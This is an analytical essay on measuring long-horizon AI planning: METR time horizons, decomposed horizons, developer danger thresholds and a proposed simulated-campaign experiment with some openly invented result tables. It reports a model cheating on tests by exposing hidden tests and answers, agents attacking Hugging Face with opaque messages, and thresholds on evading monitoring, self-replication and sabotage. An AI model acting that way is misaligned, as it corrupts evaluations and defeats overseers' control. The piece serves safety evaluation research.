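People who want a single figure for what an AI agent can do alone usually use METR's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Whether a horizon of 1,000 hours means that an agent can direct a six-month campaign depends on how METR calculates the figure and what kind of work fills those hours.

### How METR computes a time horizon

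METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in four hours and another in nine, the task counts as six hours long, the square root of 4 × 9. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

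The people METR times start with little or no knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone familiar with the project might finish the task sooner. In the tag-team test, everyone METR times would be in Bob's position, so we can learn little from the scores about what Alice gains from months on the same project.

The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success at each task length. It can be written as

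P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one in two. Suppose H is 12 hours and k is 1, a value chosen for easy arithmetic. The agent then has an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour task, so its 80% horizon is three hours.

An agent's odds of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This weakens the idea that an agent can finish a long project by redoing the pieces it gets wrong. If a project has twelve pieces and a third of them are beyond the agent, retrying will still leave four unfinished.

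The table gives METR's values for several models. The first four come from January 2026, when METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228. These four are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
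| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | |

The choice of tasks affects a model's time-horizon score. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of a later version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

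The score also doesn't reflect how an agent kept track of its work. An agent that finishes a task in one context window gets the same credit as one that finishes it in twenty bursts with good notes. So a long horizon isn't evidence that the tasks needed a continuous planner.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. It has few tasks long enough that the best models fail them. In January, 31 of its 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed humans on only five of those. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks were 16 hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

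With so few tasks, a difference of one or two solved tasks can change the estimated horizon by a factor of four. If k is 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should solve two or three of five 16-hour tasks, and an agent with a 64-hour horizon should solve four.

Cheating makes a time-horizon score even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

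Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the horizon under three ways of treating these attempts:

- Counting them as failures, METR's standard rule, gives about 11.3 hours.
- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removes the data for several of the longest tasks.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. An agent that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly. A company rescue has no hidden answer to find, so even a reliable figure that counted cheating as success would not apply to that kind of task.

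Longer tasks would also expose a weakness in how METR measures human completion times. METR averages the times of only the people who succeed, which is reasonable when most people do. A reader of METR's original study gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in about seven years. Calling it a seven-year task ignores everyone who tried and failed. Similarly, if one chief executive in three rescues her company and the successful ones take two years, calling the rescue a two-year task makes it sound more achievable than it is.

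METR has since moved towards harder, messier tasks. Its preliminary September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks chosen for what they could show about AI research, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newer evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

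### An earlier scale based on time limits

The idea of grading AI against people with limited time is older than METR's measure. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing this single threshold with a scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t and the system has no time limit.

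According to Ngo, a one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer trivia questions, and a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and write short articles. Top-level planning first appears at about one month, where his examples include founding a startup and supervising large projects. He expected a one-year AGI to beat people at nearly everything, because he thought longer projects could almost always be divided into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. He added that such knowledge often helps people, so Newman's objection could still hold.

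Ngo then extended the scale to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t, and he usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that would beat all eight billion people working together for a year. Both numbers matter because the same total hours can be divided differently. Twenty-five people working one 40-hour week put in 1,000 hours, as does one person working 25 such weeks. An AI that beats the group won't necessarily beat the individual, who has time to learn things that nobody can learn in a week.

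A commenter objected that a time limit ignores what people learned before the clock started. In the commenter's example, someone good with machines spends months taking apart one unlike anything described on the internet, and can then answer questions about it in a second that a language model could not answer at all. Ngo replied that this would be an unfair test of a one-second AGI, because the task worth comparing is the months of study.

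The commenter accepted that tasks could be classified in this way but doubted that tasks of equal length would be equally hard for AI. They expected AI to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, which takes a person about a month, but thought language models would need a new kind of algorithm to do a month of original engineering research. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people who didn't use his scale would predict.

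Ngo also predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would be better than any human at writing effective plans with many steps, but that the best people would still be better at pursuing a plan over several days. He didn't think writing plans achieved much, because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and adjust. A test that grades only the written plan would therefore miss the revisions, which make up much of top-level planning.

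### Team time

METR doesn't count fully separable work as one long task, but many projects are only partly separable. Suppose two projects would each take one person 1,000 hours. In the first, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes 100 hours, and the rest can be done at the same time. In the second, the chain takes 900 hours because nearly every decision depends on the result of the one before. A measure based on one person's working time gives both projects the same length.

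In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra reports a remedy proposed by a colleague she calls Tom. He suggested that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better guide to a task's difficulty than the time one person needs. If both teams worked without interruption or waste, they would need 100 hours for the first project and 900 for the second.

The two measures had so far been very similar on METR's tasks, which ranged in length from one second to about 20 hours. They could diverge quickly on longer projects, since people tend to divide longer work more.

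This would change how to interpret a sudden rise in scores. Suppose a large team needs 80 hours for a project that would take one person 400 hours, and 160 hours for one that would take one person 4,000 hours. An agent whose limit doubles from 80 to 160 hours of team time would then rise tenfold on the usual scale, from 400 to 4,000 hours. That rise could come from how the work divides among people, with little improvement in strategy. If Tom is right, ordinary time horizons should begin to grow faster than exponentially even if agents improve at a steady rate. In early 2026, Cotra thought this faster growth might be about to begin.

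Team time has its own problems. It includes time spent waiting, so if the scheduling company raises its price for schools and it takes three months to see which schools leave, team time would count the whole three months, though the planner may need only a few hours to think about the result. It also doesn't measure whether the same people have to stay. A project with a 900-hour chain might need one planner throughout, or it might go equally well with twenty in succession.

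### The decomposed time horizon

The second proposal comes from a comment on Greenblatt's post about large software tasks. The commenter suggested a different measure of task length for an agent that can spend any amount of computing on a task. Suppose an unlimited supply of people each work on the task for T hours and then leave. The relevant length is the smallest T that would let them finish it.

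The commenter thought T was often small for the projects that had impressed Greenblatt. One example is reproducing an existing program that comes with a set of tests. As in the compiler and Bun projects, the failing tests divide the work into small, separate jobs, so someone with a few days could reliably make progress without understanding the whole program. Searching software for security holes is also easy to divide, because different people can look in different places and then concentrate on whatever seems promising.

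A huge team working like this would make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and its code would be hard to maintain. The commenter saw roughly the same faults in AI agents' work. On this view, agents do well at these tasks largely because the tasks are easy to delegate, and the true length might be a few days or a week. They should then do worse on projects of the same total size that are hard to delegate to people who know little about the whole.

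Greenblatt broadly agreed but pointed out that he had not assumed unlimited computing. He had in mind agents that cost between 1% and 100% as much as the human work, so the human side of the comparison needs a limit too. He turned the question into a score for AI systems, the decomposed time horizon. An agent scores one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each get one week before being replaced. The team can use at most about 100 times the labour the task would normally require.

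Without a cap on labour, people with a reliable test could try one change after another until something passed, and even a very hard problem would appear to need only short stints. The cap prevents this by limiting a 1,000-hour project to 100,000 hours, which is enough for a lot of rereading and repeated work but not for trying everything.

Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that agents' decomposed horizon on easily checked software tasks was only a few days. This is consistent with his estimate of a month to several years on the ordinary scale. A one-week score on the ordinary scale means the agent can do what one person does in a week. On the decomposed scale, it means the agent can do what a long series of people could do if each worked for a week, which may include projects that would take one person years.

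An AI with a short decomposed horizon could therefore have a large practical effect. Greenblatt said that a decomposed horizon of about a week might speed up AI research a lot, while an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. He was unsure how much heavily divided labour can accomplish on the research tasks that matter most.

The commenter agreed that the effects could be large, perhaps even with the time horizons of early 2026, if developers trained agents on a wider range of tasks and did a lot of tedious work to put them to use. But unlike progress by agents that learn on the job, this progress would come mainly on work that divides easily and resembles what the agents had practised, and people would stay closely involved for longer. The commenter thought there would probably be less reason to worry about the agents' own aims early on.

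Greenblatt saw two difficulties with the new score. First, agents may become better than people at working from notes, and he thought they were already extremely good at picking up a complicated situation from a clear written description. If they do, a week-long human stint would be a poor guide to what an agent needs. Second, it is hard to predict practical effects from the score, so he suggested that forecasters might do better to keep the ordinary measure and report it separately for different kinds of task.

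Measuring the score properly would be expensive because it requires relays of skilled people. Ought's relay of programmers, with T set at ten minutes, was a small step toward this. Greenblatt and the commenter estimated from experience.

### Two projects of 1,000 hours

Two invented projects, each of which would take one capable person 1,000 hours, show how far the measures can differ. One is to rewrite a program in a new language, using the old version and a thorough set of tests. The other is to turn round the scheduling company. Relays of workers can finish the rewrite if each worker gets at least 16 hours, but the turnaround needs workers who each stay for at least 400 hours, or ten weeks.

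| Measure | Rewriting the program | Turning round the company |
|---|---|---|
| Working time for one person | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Time for a large team | 80 hours | 700 hours |
| Shortest stint with which a relay can finish | 16 hours | 400 hours |
| Fewest people in that relay | 63 | 3 |

The last row leaves out the time workers spend reading notes, so a real relay would need more people. The cap of 100,000 hours would allow up to 6,250 workers on the rewrite and 250 on the turnaround. Several workers could attempt the same piece of the rewrite and keep the version that passes the tests. The company in the turnaround can't try 250 rescue plans and keep the best, so most of the extra labour would have to go into analysis.

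Suppose an agent matches relays of people who work 40 hours each, which makes its decomposed horizon 40 hours. It should then manage the rewrite, which needs stints of only 16 hours, and fail at the turnaround, which needs stints of 400 hours.

The ordinary time horizon depends on which projects the evaluator includes. If all the 1,000-hour tasks are rewrites, the agent completes them all and its horizon is longer than 1,000 hours. If they are all turnarounds, it completes none and its horizon is shorter. With equal numbers of each, it succeeds half the time, so the fitted curve might well put its horizon at about 1,000 hours. A reader could then think the agent has an even chance of rescuing the company, when it has almost no chance.

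The projects also differ in team time, with 80 hours for one and 700 for the other. But in a different campaign, most of those 700 hours could be spent waiting for customers to respond, and short stints might then be enough.

The 400-hour figure means that three planners in succession could finish the turnaround, so the strong claim that it needs a single planner throughout would be false. It also means that 80-hour workers like those in Cotra's scheme would fail even with 100 times the normal labour, which supports the weak claim for bursts of that length. However, the relay replaces the people who carry out the plan as well as the planners. The long stints might be necessary because the chief executive takes weeks to understand the market, or because an engineer takes weeks to understand the code. The score would be the same either way, so it can't by itself show that the planning is what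 requires continuity.

### Tasks that come with an aim

All these measures involve some planning, because an agent that debugs a complex system for 12 hours has to decide what to try next and when to give up on an approach. But METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can check. The agent is given its aim, as in the controlled experiments on planning.

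In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring leaves less need for value judgements, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a mistake severely. The scheduling company, by contrast, has competitors, fourteen months of cash and only one chance to leave the right market. The list describes much of what makes strategy hard. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, because agents with longer horizons have also done larger projects outside the tests.

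METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces people may not know at first what needs doing, and their goals may change as they work. A project needs top-level planning in both situations.

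OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's estimates for its own research work. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, well below the 12 hours or more that METR had measured for older models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from such figures that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Part of the gap may come from how people estimate task length, since a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take one of METR's newcomers much longer.

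Agents' success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The gap was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the shorter and longer tasks. A high score on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of ability at another, and even these tasks were research that people had chosen.

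METR's November update comes closer to testing judgement about aims. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires deciding what is worth measuring, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task lasts for months or requires the model to change course when circumstances change, so they test only part of top-level planning. But the results suggest that agents can be much weaker at choosing a worthwhile aim than their time horizons on software would lead people to expect.

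## How could dangerous planning ability be tested?

Before testing whether an AI model could direct a harmful campaign, an evaluator has to decide how long the test should last, how many copies of the model to run and what notes the copies may keep. The right choices depend on whether top-level planning can be done in short bursts or needs one continuous planner. A wrong guess can make a dangerous model look safe, or lead a developer to hold back a harmless one.

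### What each answer means for a danger threshold

A danger threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards. If top-level planning is irreducible in the strong sense, short tests don't measure the ability that matters for this threshold, because a model could pass all of them and still be unable to keep a campaign on course. Under the same assumption, it would be reassuring if a model lost its way after a week in a long test, because running ten thousand copies for a year wouldn't make up for the missing planning ability.

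If short bursts of reasoning over notes can direct a campaign, a model's failure on a long test is much less reassuring. The model may have failed only because its context window filled up, and a series of fresh bursts might have continued the work. Testing one model in one session would then understate what the same model could do with good notes and many copies. Evaluators would instead need to know how short the bursts can be and still direct a campaign together, which is close to what Greenblatt's decomposed time horizon measures.

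If planning is irreducible only in the weak sense, safety depends on the price of computing. Suppose a relay needs thirty times as much computing as a continuous planner, which raises the cost of a harmful campaign from $20,000 to $600,000. Few criminals would pay that. But if the price of computing falls by two-thirds each year, the same campaign costs about $22,000 after three years, with the same model. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it should judge the model's safety by the later price.

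A person can also supply the strategy. Carlini and Sumner did most of the top-level planning for their software projects, and agents did nearly all the rest. A criminal group with a competent leader could work the same way, and the model's weakness at planning would then do little to protect the group's victims. Greenblatt guesses that 15 minutes of advice a day would considerably improve his agents' projects, which suggests that the leader might not need to spend much time on planning. So evaluators need to test a model both alone and with a human strategist. Tests of the model alone mostly help assess whether it could escape human control, and tests with a strategist help assess the risk of misuse.

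### Comparing agents with the best human groups

In the LessWrong essay that counts planning over years among the skills of a threatening agent, benwr says milestones such as AGI are too vague about which abilities matter. He suggests watching instead for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. Outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen have such skills now. He claims that AI agents will not threaten humanity's existence until they reach human level at strategy, and that the threat will probably follow soon afterwards.

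His definition covers action as well as advice. An agent sealed inside a perfect simulation has no strategic power, however good its plans are, and an agent on a laptop counts only if it has enough resources to compete with the best human groups. Two copies of the same model can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The definition doesn't depend on how an agent remembers things, so a relay that outdid the best human groups would count just as a continuous planner would.

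A reader objected that this standard will keep rising, because AI tools will also make the best human groups better. Agents might then become extremely powerful without ever overtaking those groups. benwr accepts that this could happen but doesn't count on it, because most tools that help people plan would also help an AI agent. The rising standard is also a practical problem for evaluators, who can't hire the world's best general staff for a two-year exercise each time a new model appears.

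The threshold is also too high for many kinds of harm. Someone who wants to extort money from a hospital only has to plan better than its security staff, who may be three overworked people. An agent that plans far worse than the best human groups could still do a great deal of damage.

### Judging a strategy before anyone has tried it

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that other people can judge an engineer's or artist's work on its merits, but nobody can confidently assess the strategy of a company's or country's leader until it has been carried out. If so, evaluators can't rely on the easiest kind of test, in which a model writes a plan and experts mark it.

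The difficulty doesn't affect every part of a harmful campaign. When a critic brought up hacking, Barak and Edelman replied that it is fairly well specified, because anyone can check whether an attack on a piece of software works. An evaluator can grade hundreds of such attacks automatically. But the strategic choices of which target to attack first and when to give up on it remain difficult to test.

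Barak and Edelman also doubted that AI would have much advantage at long-term strategy. Many real systems are chaotic, so small unknowns grow until even the best forecaster does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb. They proposed comparing a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. If they are right, strategic skill cannot rise far above the human level, and a human leader with good AI workers could be as dangerous as an AI planner.

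One critic answered that resources and technology can keep growing for a very long time, so the future doesn't settle into a pattern in which early choices stop mattering. Another pointed out that an AI with no advantage at long plans could choose short ones, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. The second reply matters more for testing because it applies even if Barak and Edelman are right about strategy.

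The earliest dangerous systems may plan badly and act anyway. According to an argument in an online discussion of AI takeover, language-model agents are particularly weak at planning over even a medium term and at coping when a plan goes wrong. The first agents capable of serious harm might therefore find that planning takes a lot of effort and do little of it. Weak systems also arrive before strong ones, so they have the first opportunity to act. The attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of a false belief about the scorer, fits this description.

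Bad plans can also succeed through repetition. If each of 40 independent attempts has a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 70%. Defenders would learn from the early failures, so the true chance would be lower. Even so, a warning threshold set at excellent strategy would miss such attempts. A test should record what an agent tries to do and what it is willing to damage on the way, as well as whether it wins.

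### What developers look for now

The main AI developers publish frameworks describing the abilities that would lead them to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three "tracked" areas, including biological and chemical weapons. Long-range autonomy, the ability closest to directing a campaign, is in a lower group of research categories. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the research categories could pose severe risks but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking, and the company is still developing threat models and tests for them.

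Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, strongly disliked this demotion and argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was emerging too quickly to leave untracked. He cited RepliBench, a new set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, as evidence that models were close to being able to copy themselves and keep running without help. RepliBench tests the components of that ability, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. An agent might pass every test but be unable to direct all the steps as a single campaign, or it might fail at a step that a human accomplice could easily do for it. OpenAI's list may change, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

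OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, comes closer to top-level planning. A model in its highest tier for loss of control outperforms leading experts on most complex projects and works alone for extended periods. It can also carry out detailed plans without detection and gain resources while people actively try to stop it. An agent that planned poorly would not reach this tier, although the tier below covers models that match an expert on sustained tasks and can reliably evade monitoring. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

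A model can reach OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy when given only a broad goal. Only the second requires top-level planning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model crossed the "Critical" cyber threshold of the Preparedness Framework, but it describes the first ability: with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit flaws without a person guiding each step. This makes Astra dangerous when used by someone who already has a strategy, but it reveals little about how well Astra can devise one itself.

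The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* outlined an exploratory way to detect a basic level of instrumental reasoning, which means working out what steps would serve a goal. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this a "tracked" level. A model reaches it when such reasoning gives it enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then carries out periodic risk assessments that include its own internal use of the model. This level concerns whether a model can get around basic oversight, which may take only an afternoon of planning.

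Google's thresholds for AI research come closer to measuring whole projects. At the automation level, AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. A relay that could do this work at ten times the cost would not meet the definition, even though a government might pay that much. At the acceleration level, Google expects the gains to come from systems of models built into workflows rather than from a model alone. It may also judge these levels partly by how much AI has sped up its own research. That evidence comes from agents that have worked for months with notes and colleagues, but it is available only after the ability is in use.

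Anthropic also defines its AI research threshold by a result. The threshold is crossed if AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018 to 2024 rate would take one. Progress here means gains in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). One continuous planner or many short bursts of reasoning could produce this result. It is also hard to assess. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

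For loss of control, Anthropic puts less weight on planning and more on opportunity. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessments, its "high-stakes sabotage" category covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, with only a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The category can therefore include an agent that plans badly but acts anyway. Anthropic applied it to Claude Mythos Preview and judged the overall risk very low. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to describing its models' capabilities and how it monitors them.

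This kind of assessment weighs many sorts of evidence rather than a single score. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report independently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes rules for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them.

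The table compares how far the wording of five thresholds takes in the things that would matter to a relay.

| Threshold | Notes and tools | Many agents | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, top cyber tier | Tools included, notes not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Sustained" operations, with no length given |
| OpenAI, top loss-of-control tier | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Extended periods, with no length given |
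| Google, stealth and awareness | Scaffolding where appropriate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Google, research automation | Scaffolding where appropriate | Implied by replacing a whole team | Implied by replacing a team's work |
| Anthropic, AI research | Any | Any | Any, because only the result counts |

A developer may allow notes or multiple agents in its tests even if its framework doesn't mention them. OpenAI treats the result of any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because a better scaffold might reveal more, and it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out. Google tries to test models with the scaffolding and computing power that users are likely to add later. Both policies make sense if long-term planning can be reduced to short bursts of reasoning over notes. But neither company specifies in its framework how long a relay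 of these bursts should run, or how good the notes should be, before a failure counts as reassuring.

A newer proposal would make this problem worse if developers relied on it alone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has suggested agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based on other evaluations and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as reasoning step by step. It wouldn't reflect the benefits of notes either, since a model's perplexity is the same whether it works in one burst or a thousand.

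*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) avoids capability thresholds because researchers don't yet understand well enough how abilities lead to loss of control. It advises decision makers to examine where an AI system works, what it could affect and what it has permission to do. A company can follow this advice without knowing whether long campaigns need one continuous planner or can be run through short bursts of reasoning over notes. For example, if agents have to write a plan down to hand it off, the company can restrict where they store their notes and have somebody read them. The notes may be hard to interpret, however, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote messages that were hard for outsiders to understand.

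### An experiment that restarts the planner

None of these frameworks can measure how much a planner loses when it has to start again from notes. An experiment could measure this with a harmless simulated campaign. Suppose agents have to keep the scheduling company in business for 24 simulated months. They receive sales reports, complaints and messages from staff, and they can change prices, assign engineers, borrow money or leave a market. They learn nothing about weapons or hacking, but they have to set priorities, gain resources and change course, as they would in a harmful campaign.

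The campaign has to be short enough for a continuous agent to keep the whole record in its context window. If each month produces 25,000 tokens of text, including the agent's own reasoning, a 24-month campaign produces 600,000 tokens, which fits in a window of a million. Since a crowded window can harm recall, evaluators should repeat the test with a record a quarter as long.

The experiment needs six arrangements:

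1. One continuous agent plans and does the work, with its full history in view.
2. The same agent restarts every month with an empty window and notes of up to 20,000 tokens.
3. A planner directs workers, and nobody restarts.
4. A planner directs workers, and only the planner restarts every month.
5. A strong model plans and weak models do the work, without restarts.
6. A weak model plans and strong models do the work, without restarts.

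An evaluator needs the third arrangement to tell whether a difference between the restarted planner and the single continuous agent comes from the restarts or from splitting planning and work between agents.

Each arrangement gets the same amount of computing, including the computing used to read and write notes. Each new token takes more computing in a fuller window. By the last month, the continuous agent's window holds nearly 600,000 tokens, while a monthly burst never has more than 45,000. A burst therefore uses less computing per token, which leaves more for checking conclusions or rereading old records. Giving both arrangements the same number of words instead would remove this advantage.

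Until month nine, the company's best course is to repair its product for hospitals and leave the schools market. Then an association of hospitals begins offering its members free scheduling software, which makes the original plan wrong. The planner isn't told about this. Over the next three months, a few sales calls lead nowhere, two hospitals ask for shorter contracts, and a support request mentions another program. A planner that connects these signs in time can turn to the shops market or sell the company.

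In half the runs, the free software never appears. The same number of small disappointments occur, but for unrelated reasons, and the original plan remains the best one. Without these runs, an agent that changes its strategy every month would seem good at adapting. In all the runs, evaluators record when the planner first suspects a problem, when it changes the plan, and whether the company is solvent at the end.

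### What the results would mean

The numbers below are invented. They show the share of companies still solvent after 24 months, with 100 runs for each figure.

| Arrangement | Plan stays right | Plan becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous agent | 70% | 52% |
| Same agent, restarted monthly | 68% | 31% |
| Planner and workers, nobody restarted | 72% | 55% |
| Planner and workers, only planner restarted | 70% | 34% |
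| Strong planner, weak workers | 61% | 46% |
| Weak planner, strong workers | 58% | 17% |

Restarting the single agent lowers performance by only two percentage points when the plan stays right, but by 21 when the plan becomes wrong. The notes seem good enough for continuing a plan but not for discovering that it has failed. Restarting only the planner also lowers performance by 21 points after the shock, so most of the loss comes from interrupting the planning. An evaluator who tested only the stable campaign would have concluded that restarts hardly matter.

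The last two rows concern skill instead of memory. After the shock, the team with weak workers scores 9 points lower than the team of strong models, and the team with a weak planner scores 38 points lower. On these figures, a model too weak to plan could still be dangerous if a person or a stronger model planned for it. Safeguards on it would then matter more than its own score suggests.

The evaluator can separate the strong sense of irreducible from the weak by giving the restarted agent more compute. Suppose tripling its compute raises its survival rate after the shock from 31% to 50%. The restarted agent can then nearly match the continuous one, so about three times the compute makes up for most of the lost continuity. If the rate stays near 31% with ten or thirty times the compute, that supports the strong sense, but only for this model with these notes and bursts of this length. Better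 notes might still close the gap.

The evaluator can check whether the notes left out something important by also letting each new burst search the complete log. If survival improves, they did. If it doesn't, the planner had the evidence but failed to see what it meant. Changing the interval between restarts from a month to a week or a quarter would show how long a burst has to be for the planner to adapt well. If planners restarted monthly adapted well and those restarted weekly didn't, a danger threshold could depend on whether a model can sustain month-long bursts.

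Other patterns would point to different conclusions:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The restarted agent does as well as the continuous one, even after the shock | Monthly bursts over notes are enough for a campaign of this kind |
| The restarted agent does worse even when the plan stays right | Notes are losing ordinary facts or commitments |
| The restarted agent adapts sooner than the continuous one | The continuous agent is clinging to its earlier reasoning |
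| Every arrangement fails after the shock | The models lack strategic judgement, with or without memory |
| Weak workers do more harm than a weak planner | Execution is the bottleneck, so better workers could quickly raise the danger |

Failure under every arrangement would be the easiest result to misread. It would show that continuity wasn't enough for these models to succeed, but not that a better model could succeed without it.

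A person could also do the planning while AI agents do the work. This would be a small version of Barak and Edelman's comparison between two companies, and it would directly measure how much more harm a model that plans badly could do with a human strategist. It would take much longer, because people can't play hundreds of simulated years in an afternoon.

### Cost and chance

Testing six arrangements in two versions of the campaign, with 100 runs each, would take 1,200 runs. If each run cost as much as Carlini's compiler, the experiment would cost about $24 million. At $1,000 a run it would cost $1.2 million, which a large developer could afford but most university groups could not.

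Fewer runs would leave too much to chance. With 100 runs of each kind, the 21-point loss has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. With ten runs, the margin is about 42 points, so the experiment couldn't show which arrangement was better. Even 100 runs are too few to interpret the two-point loss in the stable campaign, where the true effect could be anything from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 15.

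Experiments with software agents can use fewer runs because, unlike with people, an evaluator can save a run at the end of month eight, with all the agent's text, and continue it more than once. In one branch the planner keeps its history, and in the other a new planner takes over from the notes. Both branches have the same company and face the same outside events. Suppose that, of 100 saved companies, both branches survive in 27 cases and neither in 44, while only the continuous planner survives in 25 and only its replacement in 4. The survival rates are again 52% and 31%, but the margin of error for the difference falls from 13 points to 10, so about half as many runs would give the original precision. However, this design tests only one handoff at a critical moment, so it could miss any damage that accumulates over 23 handoffs.

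Evaluators also learn little about other campaigns by repeating one. A hundred runs of the scheduling company measure how well planners cope with that company, which might happen to suit good note-takers. Suppose the effect of restarts has a standard deviation of 15 points across simulated campaigns. With four campaigns, the average effect would have a standard error of at least 7.5 points, however many times the evaluator repeated each one. Ten campaigns with 30 runs each would be more informative than one with 300.

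Even a good decision can end in bankruptcy if a large customer fails. After each important choice, evaluators could copy the simulated company, let a simple program manage it, and repeat this several hundred times to see how often each option worked out. This avoids part of Barak and Edelman's difficulty, because evaluators can carry out a strategy many times in a simulation before judging it. However, the judgement depends on how accurate the simulation is, and a simple program may carry out a subtle plan badly.

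### Models that recognise the test, and missing opponents

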